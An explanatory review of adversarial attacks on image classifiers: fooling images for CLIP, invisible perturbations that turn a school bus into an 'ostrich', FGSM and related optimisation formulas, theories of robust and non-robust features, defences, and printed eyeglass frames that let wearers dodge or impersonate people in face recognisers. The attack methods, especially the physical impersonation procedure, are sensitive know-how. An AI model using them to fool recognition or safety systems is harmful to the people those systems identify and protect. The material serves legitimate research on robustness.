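Freiberger and colleagues then made a single picture for 25 ImageNet labels, and it outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs in those categories. On the 975 labels not used in the search, it still outscored 87.3% of photographs on average. A picture made by a search without access to CLIP's weights outscored 97.92% of photographs on the 25 chosen labels. Two newer image-text models, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

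This failure differs from the striped bus case. A classifier compares several labels for one picture, so a picture that matches ten captions about equally well would probably leave CLIP's confidence spread among them. An image search compares many pictures for one caption, so that same picture could come first for many search terms.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to a known gap between the lists of numbers CLIP produces for pictures and those it produces for captions. The two kinds of list form separate clusters, so no ordinary photograph gets very close to its caption, but a picture unlike any photograph can get closer to many captions at once. When the researchers shifted the clusters towards each other, the picture made for 25 labels outscored only 3.2% of photographs, down from 99.92%. However, a new search against the adjusted model found a picture that outscored 63.2%.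 The adjustment made the model harder to fool, but by much less than the old picture's result suggested.

Recent tests of vision-language models, which answer in words, have used pictures that people can still recognise. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) reported that the older models GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus stayed overconfident as image quality got worse. *OODBench* (2026) found that models were less accurate on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used subtly altered pictures to mislead newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

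None of these tests gave a model a meaningless pattern and asked what object it was, so they don't show whether a current model would call yellow and black stripes a school bus or just stripes.

### Using an image generator as a classifier

The 2015 prediction that generative models would be harder to fool held for Schott and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier. They started from random noise and used gradient ascent to push the confidence in a chosen digit to 90%. Conventional networks reached that level on unrecognisable images, but the generative classifier did not. The test covered only small pictures of ten simple shapes.

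Generative models can now produce realistic photographs of almost anything. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from a picture under the guidance of a caption. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used them to classify pictures as follows:

1. The program adds noise to the picture.
2. The model reconstructs the picture from the noisy copy, once for each category, with a caption such as "A bad photo of a school bus".
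3. The program measures how far each reconstruction is from the original.
4. It repeats this with different amounts of noise and chooses the category with the smallest average error.

In symbols, the chosen category is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\, w_t \, \lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

where $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is its copy with noise level $t$, $\tilde{x}(x_t, y)$ is the reconstruction for category $y$, and $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. A small error indicates that the picture is probable for that category, so the error stands in for $p(x \mid y)$. If all categories are equally common, the smallest error then marks the most probable label.

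This rule only compares the categories with one another, so it could still label stripes a school bus. The program would also have to check whether the smallest error is small in absolute terms. Even that might not be enough, because a plain picture can be easy to reconstruct without resembling any photograph.

Jaini and colleagues tested three image generators on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, but not on fooling images. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the generators nearly always classified it by shape, as people do. When the diffusion model Imagen's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 99% of the time, compared with 96% for people and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

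But the noise may explain much of this, because it hides fine texture more than broad outlines. When Jaini and colleagues added similar noise to a ResNet-50's training and test pictures, its figure rose from 21% to 78%, although the network had no generative training.

The generators were also less accurate than a very large vision transformer, which averaged 80% over the 17 sets. Imagen averaged 71%, the same as CLIP with its best captions. All three generators did much worse than people on rotated pictures. They were too slow for practical use because the model has to produce at least one reconstruction per category.

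### Shortcuts and backgrounds

A generative classifier might also avoid shortcuts, because it has to learn more about a picture than what separates the labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on four image tasks and one text task in which the test examples differ from the training data. In one task, Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. On the group with the lowest accuracy, a standard classifier was right 32.2% of the time, while a diffusion model trained on the same photographs was right 79.4% of the time. The generative classifiers did best on the difficult examples in all five tasks, but in one they led the best alternative by only half a percentage point.

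Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training objective. Once a standard classifier can label a photograph confidently from the watery background, it learns little more from that photograph. A generative model must account for the whole picture, so it keeps learning from the same photograph.

Measurements in the text task fit this explanation, since the training signal from typical examples soon faded in the standard model but not in the generative one. Li and colleagues also trained a standard model to predict the text itself as well as the label, which amounts to learning $p(x)$ alongside $p(y \mid x)$. Its accuracy on the hardest group stayed at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier, so learning which inputs are likely was not enough by itself to stop the model from relying on shortcuts.

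The advantage depends on the data. In a simulation with one reliable feature and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, a simple generative classifier nearly ignored the shortcut after 16 examples. When Li and colleagues made the reliable feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than its standard counterpart. Generative classifiers favour features that vary little within a category. A school bus's paint varies less between photographs than its outline does, so a generative classifier might rely on yellow and black too.

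Later evidence is less favourable. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an image-text model that shares its caption network. They changed the backgrounds of photographs from 20 categories but kept the objects.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
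| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Altered colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Altered texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

The diffusion classifier dropped 19 points on the altered textures, and OpenCLIP dropped seven. Fathi and colleagues attribute the diffusion classifier's drop to the way it adds up errors over the whole picture. A background that fills most of the frame contributes most of the error, whatever object is in front of it.

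Large objects have a similar effect. In scenes with several objects, the researchers gave each model the correct caption and a version with one object changed. The diffusion classifier chose correctly 95% of the time when the false caption changed the largest object, but only 59% when it changed a smaller one. OpenCLIP scored 99.7% and 77%. However, the diffusion classifier was less likely than OpenCLIP to attribute one object's colour to another. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different design, showed the same tendencies in a smaller test.

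The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Li and colleagues trained their models from scratch on each task and compared them with standard classifiers trained on the same data. Fathi and colleagues used a ready-made generator and compared it with a strong image-text model. Still, the need to account for every pixel seems to both help and hurt. It makes a model learn about the bird as well as the water during training, but it can also lead the model to give the water too much weight when classifying an image. Neither study included fooling images, so the 2015 prediction still hasn't been tested directly on pictures as varied as ImageNet's.

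### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures

Another defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check on whether the picture resembles the training data. The check gives each picture a familiarity score, and the system gives no answer if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more unfamiliar pictures but also more familiar ones. Researchers therefore often set it so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass.

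The simplest familiarity score is the classifier's own confidence, but it is little use against fooling images because the search that produces them raises that confidence. Many other methods compare the network's internal responses to a picture with its responses to the training photographs.

An approach based on CLIP adds captions for things that aren't on the list, so that an unfamiliar picture can match one of those instead. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), a version of this approach with ImageNet as the familiar set mistook 21.59% of unfamiliar pictures for familiar ones on average. The rate was 1.05% for a set of nature photographs and 38.21% for a set of textures.

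Some of those apparent errors may be correct answers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected common test sets for *In or Out?* and found ImageNet objects in about 20% of the texture pictures, even in a version that other researchers had cleaned. Pictures labelled "striped", for instance, often show zebras, which are an ImageNet category.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also proposed 17 very simple tests, including plain black, white and grey images, and some of the more sophisticated methods failed them. With one modern convolutional network, two methods that examine internal responses accepted every plain black, white and grey image, although a simple check of the network's confidence rejected them all. One of those two methods rejected them all when used with a particular vision transformer, so a check that works on one network can fail completely on another.

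*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 22 methods of rejecting unfamiliar pictures, using close-ups, mostly of food, from an industrial sorting machine. The threshold was set to accept 99% of familiar pictures rather than 95%, because a factory can't afford to discard 5% of its good products. Most of the methods then let through more than 30% of pictures that were unrelated to the task, such as ordinary photographs of places, or that imitated camera faults.

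The best method accepted none of the unrelated photographs and 2.4% of the artificial images. It made more errors on objects that looked more like the familiar ones. In a task about almonds, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets even at the looser 95% setting. Krumpl and colleagues consider reliable rejection an unsolved problem.

Fooling images might belong to the easier group, because they look nothing like photographs. But the pictures in these comparisons weren't found by searching for images that pass the check, and an attacker could include the familiarity score in such a search. Freiberger and colleagues trained a separate network to detect fooling images made for CLIP, and it was right 99.01% of the time. The test and training images were made by the same procedure, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise fooling images made another way.

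## A school bus labelled an ostrich after an invisible change

The striped picture contained no bus, but an experiment from about a year earlier had shown that a network could also mislabel a photograph of a real one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, including one of a school bus, and altered each too slightly for people to notice. AlexNet then gave the label "ostrich" to all the altered photographs they showed. They had chosen the photographs at random and hadn't left out any failures.

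Across 64 photographs, the change averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

The altered bus is almost identical to an ordinary photograph, the kind of image the network handles well. The usual explanation for the mistake with the stripes, that they look nothing like the training photographs, is therefore hard to apply here. Szegedy and colleagues noted that researchers had assumed a tiny change to a picture would not change its label.

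### Searching for the smallest change

The evolutionary search for fooling images rewarded high confidence and ignored what the picture looked like. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. If $x$ is the photograph, $r$ the change, $f$ the classifier and $l$ the chosen label, the problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

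The length $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all $m$ pixel values. The last condition keeps every value between black and full brightness.

The smallest change that produces the label "ostrich" is hard to compute exactly, so the search instead minimises the size of the change, multiplied by a constant $c$, plus the classifier's loss for that label. Training reduces the same loss by adjusting the weights, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

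The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made images of handwritten digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, but in chosen directions, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change in its input. The limit was 2.75 times for the first layer and 10 times for the second, and the limits for all eight layers multiply to nearly 800,000. These limits don't prove that changes grow that much, but low limits would have ruled it out.

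Perturbations made for one network also caused errors in others. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations computed for one network raised the other's error rate to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the perturbations were enlarged by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally large noise. The networks had no training images in common, so overfitting to particular examples can't explain the shared errors. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but lie close to almost every picture, just as there is a rational number close to every real number.

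### Many small changes added together

Goodfellow and colleagues, who included two members of the 2013 team, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a classifier computes a category's score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the list of changes to the inputs, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

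An attacker who can change each input by at most $\epsilon$ raises the score the most by adding $\epsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score, so with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total rise is $\epsilon m n$.

Take 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01. Each input adds only 0.001 to the score, but together they add

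$$10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10$$

If "school bus" had led "ostrich" by eight points and these were the only categories, "ostrich" would now lead by two, with 88% confidence. For AlexNet's 150,528 inputs, the same calculation gives a shift of about 150 points.

The sum also explains why random noise is much less harmful. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.1, a hundredth as much.

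Real networks are only roughly linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues tried an attack that treats the whole network as linear near the photograph:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the correct label $y$, $\theta$ are the weights, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attack shifts every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. It takes one step, whereas the 2013 method needed a lengthy search. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of test pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

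Under this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions. Any large enough change in roughly the right direction will cause an error, and networks that learned similar weights will share many of these directions. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the idea that a generative model would resist such changes because it learns which pictures are likely. Their model misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of altered ones. They tested only one early model, but the result shows that generative training isn't enough by itself to prevent these errors.

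The linear account is incomplete. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that some adversarial examples work even where the network is clearly not behaving linearly, and that less linear classifiers haven't turned out to be more robust. The account also doesn't explain why the network gave weight to such faint patterns, only how thousands of small changes add up to the label "ostrich".

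### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks use these patterns because they help to identify objects in ordinary photographs. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

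$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, y \cdot f(x) \,\right] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta) \,\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful in ordinary pictures, but the worst permitted change reverses its relation to the label.

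Suppose a classifier tells buses (+1) from ostriches (−1), and a measure of yellowness averages 0.8 for buses and −0.8 for ostriches, which gives it a usefulness of 0.8. If an invisible change can shift this measure by at most 0.1, its usefulness falls only to 0.7, and the feature is robust. Suppose a faint, fine-grained pattern is just as useful in ordinary photographs, but the same invisible change can shift it by 2. Its usefulness falls to −1.2, so it points to the wrong label.

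Ordinary training rewards both features equally, so Ilyas and colleagues expected networks to learn both.

### Training on apparently mislabelled pictures

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with an experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. They perturbed each training photograph slightly so that this network gave it the next label on the list. A bird became a "cat", for instance, and a deer a "dog".
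3. They replaced the correct label with the new one. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection alone.
5. They tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

Spread evenly over a picture, the change would shift each brightness value by little more than two steps out of 255. In another version, the researchers chose each new label at random instead of always using the next one. They repeated both versions on a part of ImageNet, grouped into nine broad categories such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

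| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, always the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, because the nine ImageNet groups differ greatly in size. Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten categories would give 10% accuracy. In the next-label version, a network that had learned from the visible objects would do worse than guessing and nearly always be wrong. Every bird in its training data was labelled "cat", so it would call an ordinary bird a cat.

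Yet the new network classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. Its training data contained no recognisable cats labelled "cat", so it must have learned something about cats from the perturbations added to birds. What it learned could help on unaltered photographs only if real pictures of cats contain similar patterns. If the perturbations had merely exploited an accident in the first network's weights, a new network could have learned to detect them, but that would not have helped it recognise ordinary cats.

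Ilyas and colleagues also did roughly the reverse. They built a training set that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist perturbations. An ordinary network trained on those pictures correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs and 21.85% of photographs altered by an attack of the size used in the main experiment. A network trained on the original photographs got none right under that attack. Removing features from the training pictures therefore made an ordinarily trained network somewhat more robust.

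The theory would also explain why perturbations transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of those features can mislead several networks. Among five network designs, those that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also the ones that the original perturbations fooled most often. By contrast, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that programs written separately and in haste would be unlikely to share the same bug.

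### Replies and replications

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with its authors' replies. Two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the relabelling result with their own code, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

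Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label pictures, so such traces probably explain part of that version's success. After training on the next-label pictures, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% in the table, although lower, is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

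In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that carry no such information. His program pushed one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks' answers correct. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but they led a newly trained network to the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned from the visible objects instead, so it labelled birds as cats.

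His replication with standard perturbations also suggests that the strength of the original effect depends on the details of the experiment. When the change to each pixel value was limited, the new network gave 23.7% of ordinary photographs the correct label and 40.4% the shifted label, so it had learned from the perturbations, but more from the visible objects.

Nakkiran then showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the pictures have no fragile features to learn. His pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a rule based on overall brightness would give the same answer even if every pixel value changed by up to 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test picture when pixel values changed by 0.01.

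Another objection concerned what the new network was copying. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that networks can also learn to classify ordinary pictures from another network's mistakes, without any perturbations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, gave the example of a mediocre network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and might label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such errors would learn to associate green with frogs. They agreed that their own experiment passes features between networks in a similar way. But a feature passed on this way helps with new photographs only if it was informative to begin with.

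They also said they had meant only that removing bugs won't be enough while useful non-robust features remain, not that every adversarial example comes from useful features. This is compatible with Nakkiran's results, which show that both kinds of perturbation exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and reserves the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

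### Whether the features are useful outside label training

The 2019 experiments used networks trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) whether other training methods could also use non-robust features. They built one version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly robust features and another that kept mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version in four ways: predicting labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. The last three methods don't use labels, so the researchers then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

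Li, Wang and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary photographs, and took the lowest of the four results. This was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features worked well for predicting labels but poorly for the other methods. Perturbations also transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

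This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it. A pattern that predicts "cat" in new photographs carries information about the category, even if a network trained to fill in hidden patches doesn't learn it. But if the patterns described cats the way ears and fur do, they should probably have been more useful to networks trained by other methods.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur alongside larger ones that people can interpret. A perturbation could then change the small pattern while leaving the larger one intact.

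### Overlapping features

More recent explanations concern how networks store features. A network often has to represent more features than it has numbers to represent them with. ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50, computes ImageNet's 1,000 category scores from only 512 numbers. If each feature is a direction in a 512-dimensional space, 1,000 directions can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

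Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, wrote the network's reading of feature $j$ as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers, $a_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is present and $v_j$ is its direction. The sum is interference from other features. In ordinary photographs most features are absent, so the sum stays small. An attacker can raise many of them slightly at the same time. If 200 features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading for "ostrich" rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' sum, with features in place of pixels.

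In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the most harmful perturbation from the overlaps alone. It pointed in nearly the same direction as the perturbations that a standard attack found, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The share of perturbations that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features became more similarly arranged. Vision transformers trained on small photographs also showed the predicted structure, although the researchers had narrowed most of them to force more overlap. The researchers conclude that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but is not necessary.

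Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also found that small networks whose features overlapped more were easier to attack. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attackers raise many features at once. But both figures depend on a second network that estimates which features are active. Nobody can yet change the overlap in a full-sized network to test whether this affects its robustness.

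If overlap is the main cause, a perturbation that produces "ostrich" may contain little that is characteristic of ostriches. That seems hard to reconcile with a new network learning to recognise cats from perturbed pictures of birds. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in themselves, but they didn't test this. Their suggestion would be more plausible if separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways, as Stevinson and colleagues found in their artificial examples.

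### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train the network on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. For each batch of photographs, the training program first searches for perturbations that mislead the current network, and then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely on the perturbed pictures. Formally, it minimises the worst loss an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y) \,\right]$$

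The program has to compute new perturbations throughout training, because old ones stop working as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack for this in 2014. On altered digits, the network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Later versions use stronger attacks with several steps, which makes training much slower. Ilyas and colleagues used seven steps per batch.

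Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training in their CIFAR-10 tests raised accuracy under the attack used in the relabelling experiment from 0% to 70.9%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.25% to 90.83%, almost doubling the number of errors.

If non-robust features are useful, adversarial training should reduce accuracy somewhat, because it stops the network from relying on them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can exist. Gorton and Lewis would also expect a loss, because reducing the overlap leaves room for fewer features. But the loss isn't inevitable for every task. Ilyas and colleagues described a simple task in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training wouldn't find that classifier. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial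 training reduced the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

Adversarially trained networks also respond to patterns that make more sense to people. Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network's internal responses closely matched its responses to a real photograph. The resulting image resembled the photograph when the network was adversarially trained, but not when it was an ordinary network, even though the internal responses were close in both cases.

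The likely reason is that a feature survives the attack only if a small change to the pixels can't reverse it. This favours large, high-contrast patterns, which people can see too. In that sense, adversarial training builds in a human judgement about which differences between pictures should matter. Gorton and Lewis add that features should be easier to interpret individually when they overlap less. In their small networks, adversarial training roughly halved the interference between features.

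### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a network still classifies correctly under attack, so it depends on how strong the attack is. Many defences looked strong only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and found that most of the earlier figures were too high by over ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the standard defence.

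*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 photographs. Eleven of the networks correctly classified between 69.6% and 79.1% of the unaltered photographs. Under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by at most four of the 255 brightness steps, their accuracy was between 38.8% and 53.6%. The table shows four of these networks.

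| Network | Year | Unaltered photographs | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (convolutional) | 2020 | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 2022 | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S with modified first layers (convolutional) | 2023 | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 2024 | 79.1% | 53.1% |

Networks have become more robust without losing ordinary accuracy, but even the better ones in this table fail on nearly half the photographs after a change of four brightness steps. These figures also cover only attacks that change every pixel a little. A pattern printed on eyeglass frames, for example, changes a small part of the picture by far more than the four-step limit allows. In their comment for Distill, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer urged researchers to study a much wider range of changes, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed.

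## Printed eyeglass frames that change who a face recogniser sees

The change that made a network label a school bus an ostrich covered the whole photograph, was too faint to see and existed only in a digital file. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tested whether people could mislead a network with something they wore in front of a camera. They printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames. When Lujo Bauer, one of the researchers, wore a pair, a face recogniser labelled him as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs.

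Someone wearing such frames may be trying to be identified as anyone else ("dodging") or as one specific person ("impersonation"). Impersonation is harder because only one wrong answer counts.

The recognisers were classifiers whose categories were people. Sharif and colleagues started from an existing network trained on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. The researchers weren't among those celebrities, so they kept nearly all of the network's layers and trained a new final stage on about 40 photographs per person. One version covered ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. Another covered 143, three of the researchers and 140 celebrities. Both identified the right person in about 97% of new photographs.

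### How a small pattern can outweigh a face

The researchers first worked with digital files and let their program alter the whole face. It succeeded every time, with changes that averaged 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would hide such a small change, so a pattern that someone can wear has to be much stronger.

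The frames covered only about 6.5% of the picture, but the program could give them almost any colour. Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation for a linear classifier implies that an invisible change to every value in a picture of this size could shift a score by about 150 points. With the same weights, changing only the 9,800 or so values in the frames by 0.5 each could shift it by 490. The rest of the face still raises the score for the wearer's own name, but the recogniser picks the name with the highest score, and the frames can lower the wearer's score while raising someone else's.

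The position of the frames probably helps as well, because they cross the nose and surround the eyes. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, measured which parts of a face matter most to nine recognisers. The nose made up between 18.9% and 29.7% of the most important areas. Covering the most relevant 1% of pixels lowered the similarity between two photographs of one person by 0.115, on a scale from −1 to 1, while covering random positions lowered it by 0.029.

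In digital tests, the frames alone kept all three networks from recognising any of the subjects. Impersonation always worked on the two smaller networks and in 91.67% of attempts on the network that covered 2,622 people. Sharif and colleagues suspected that some attempts failed because, when a network covers many people, the regions it assigns to others sometimes lie between the wearer's and the target's.

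### Surviving a turn of the head

A pattern computed for one photograph may fail on the next, because even a slight turn of the head changes the pixels. The program therefore looked for a single pattern that worked on a whole set of photographs of the wearer, and it moved and tilted the frames a little at every step. Apart from a term that kept the colours printable, it solved

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}(x + r, t) + \kappa \, TV(r)$$

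where $X$ is the set of photographs, $r$ the pattern, $t$ the target person and $\mathcal{L}$ the classifier's loss for that person. $TV(r)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\kappa$ sets how much they count.

The second term favours smooth patches of colour. Cameras don't reliably capture extreme contrasts between adjacent pixels, so a pattern that depended on them would work as a digital image but fail when someone wore the printed frames. Smooth patches also look more like ordinary frames.

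### Six attempts at impersonation

Bauer, Sruti Bhagavatula and Mahmood Sharif wore the frames themselves. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. The program that designed the frames had full access to the networks' weights and chose colours for one wearer and one network at a time. Without the frames, the networks identified all three people correctly in every photograph.

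The researchers chose the targets at random. The last column of the table counts only answers above a confidence threshold, 85% for the smaller network and 90% for the larger. At these thresholds, the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine matches.

| Wearer | People on the list | Target | Labelled as the target | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 10 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
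| Bhagavatula | 10 | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Sharif, larger frames | 10 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Bauer | 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | 143 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| Sharif | 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The Jovovich result, the best known of the six, is much weaker when the system applies a threshold, as a real one normally would. Two of the other attempts never passed it. The experiment shows that impersonation is possible under favourable conditions, but three wearers and six targets are too few to give a reliable success rate. Dodging was easier, and in five of six tests the frames prevented the system from recognising the wearer in at least 97% of photographs.

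Sharif and colleagues also fooled Face++, a commercial service, without access to its weights. The service returned only its three most likely names and their scores. They added glasses to photographs digitally and adjusted the colours according to these results. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, but nobody wore these glasses in front of a camera. Randomly coloured glasses were enough for dodging in several photographs.

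The same four researchers improved the frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). They trained a network to generate patterns that resembled real frames and misled the recogniser. In video of the same three people moving their heads, the recogniser identified the wearer as the target in 68% of images on average with the new frames, compared with 31% for the 2016 method. The comparison favours the new frames because the researchers chose another target when those frames failed, and in one case they did so three times.

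Head pose still affected the odds of success, but the effect depended on the network. Turning the head ten degrees to the side, up or down roughly halved the odds on the type of network used in 2016. Tilting it ten degrees up or down roughly tripled the odds on OpenFace, a more compact design.

### Glasses as evidence of identity

In the sixth dodging test in 2016, Sharif's frames didn't hide him from the ten-person network in any photograph. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, and the researchers conjectured that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. When they enlarged his frames to 10% of the picture, the network misidentified him in 80% of photographs.

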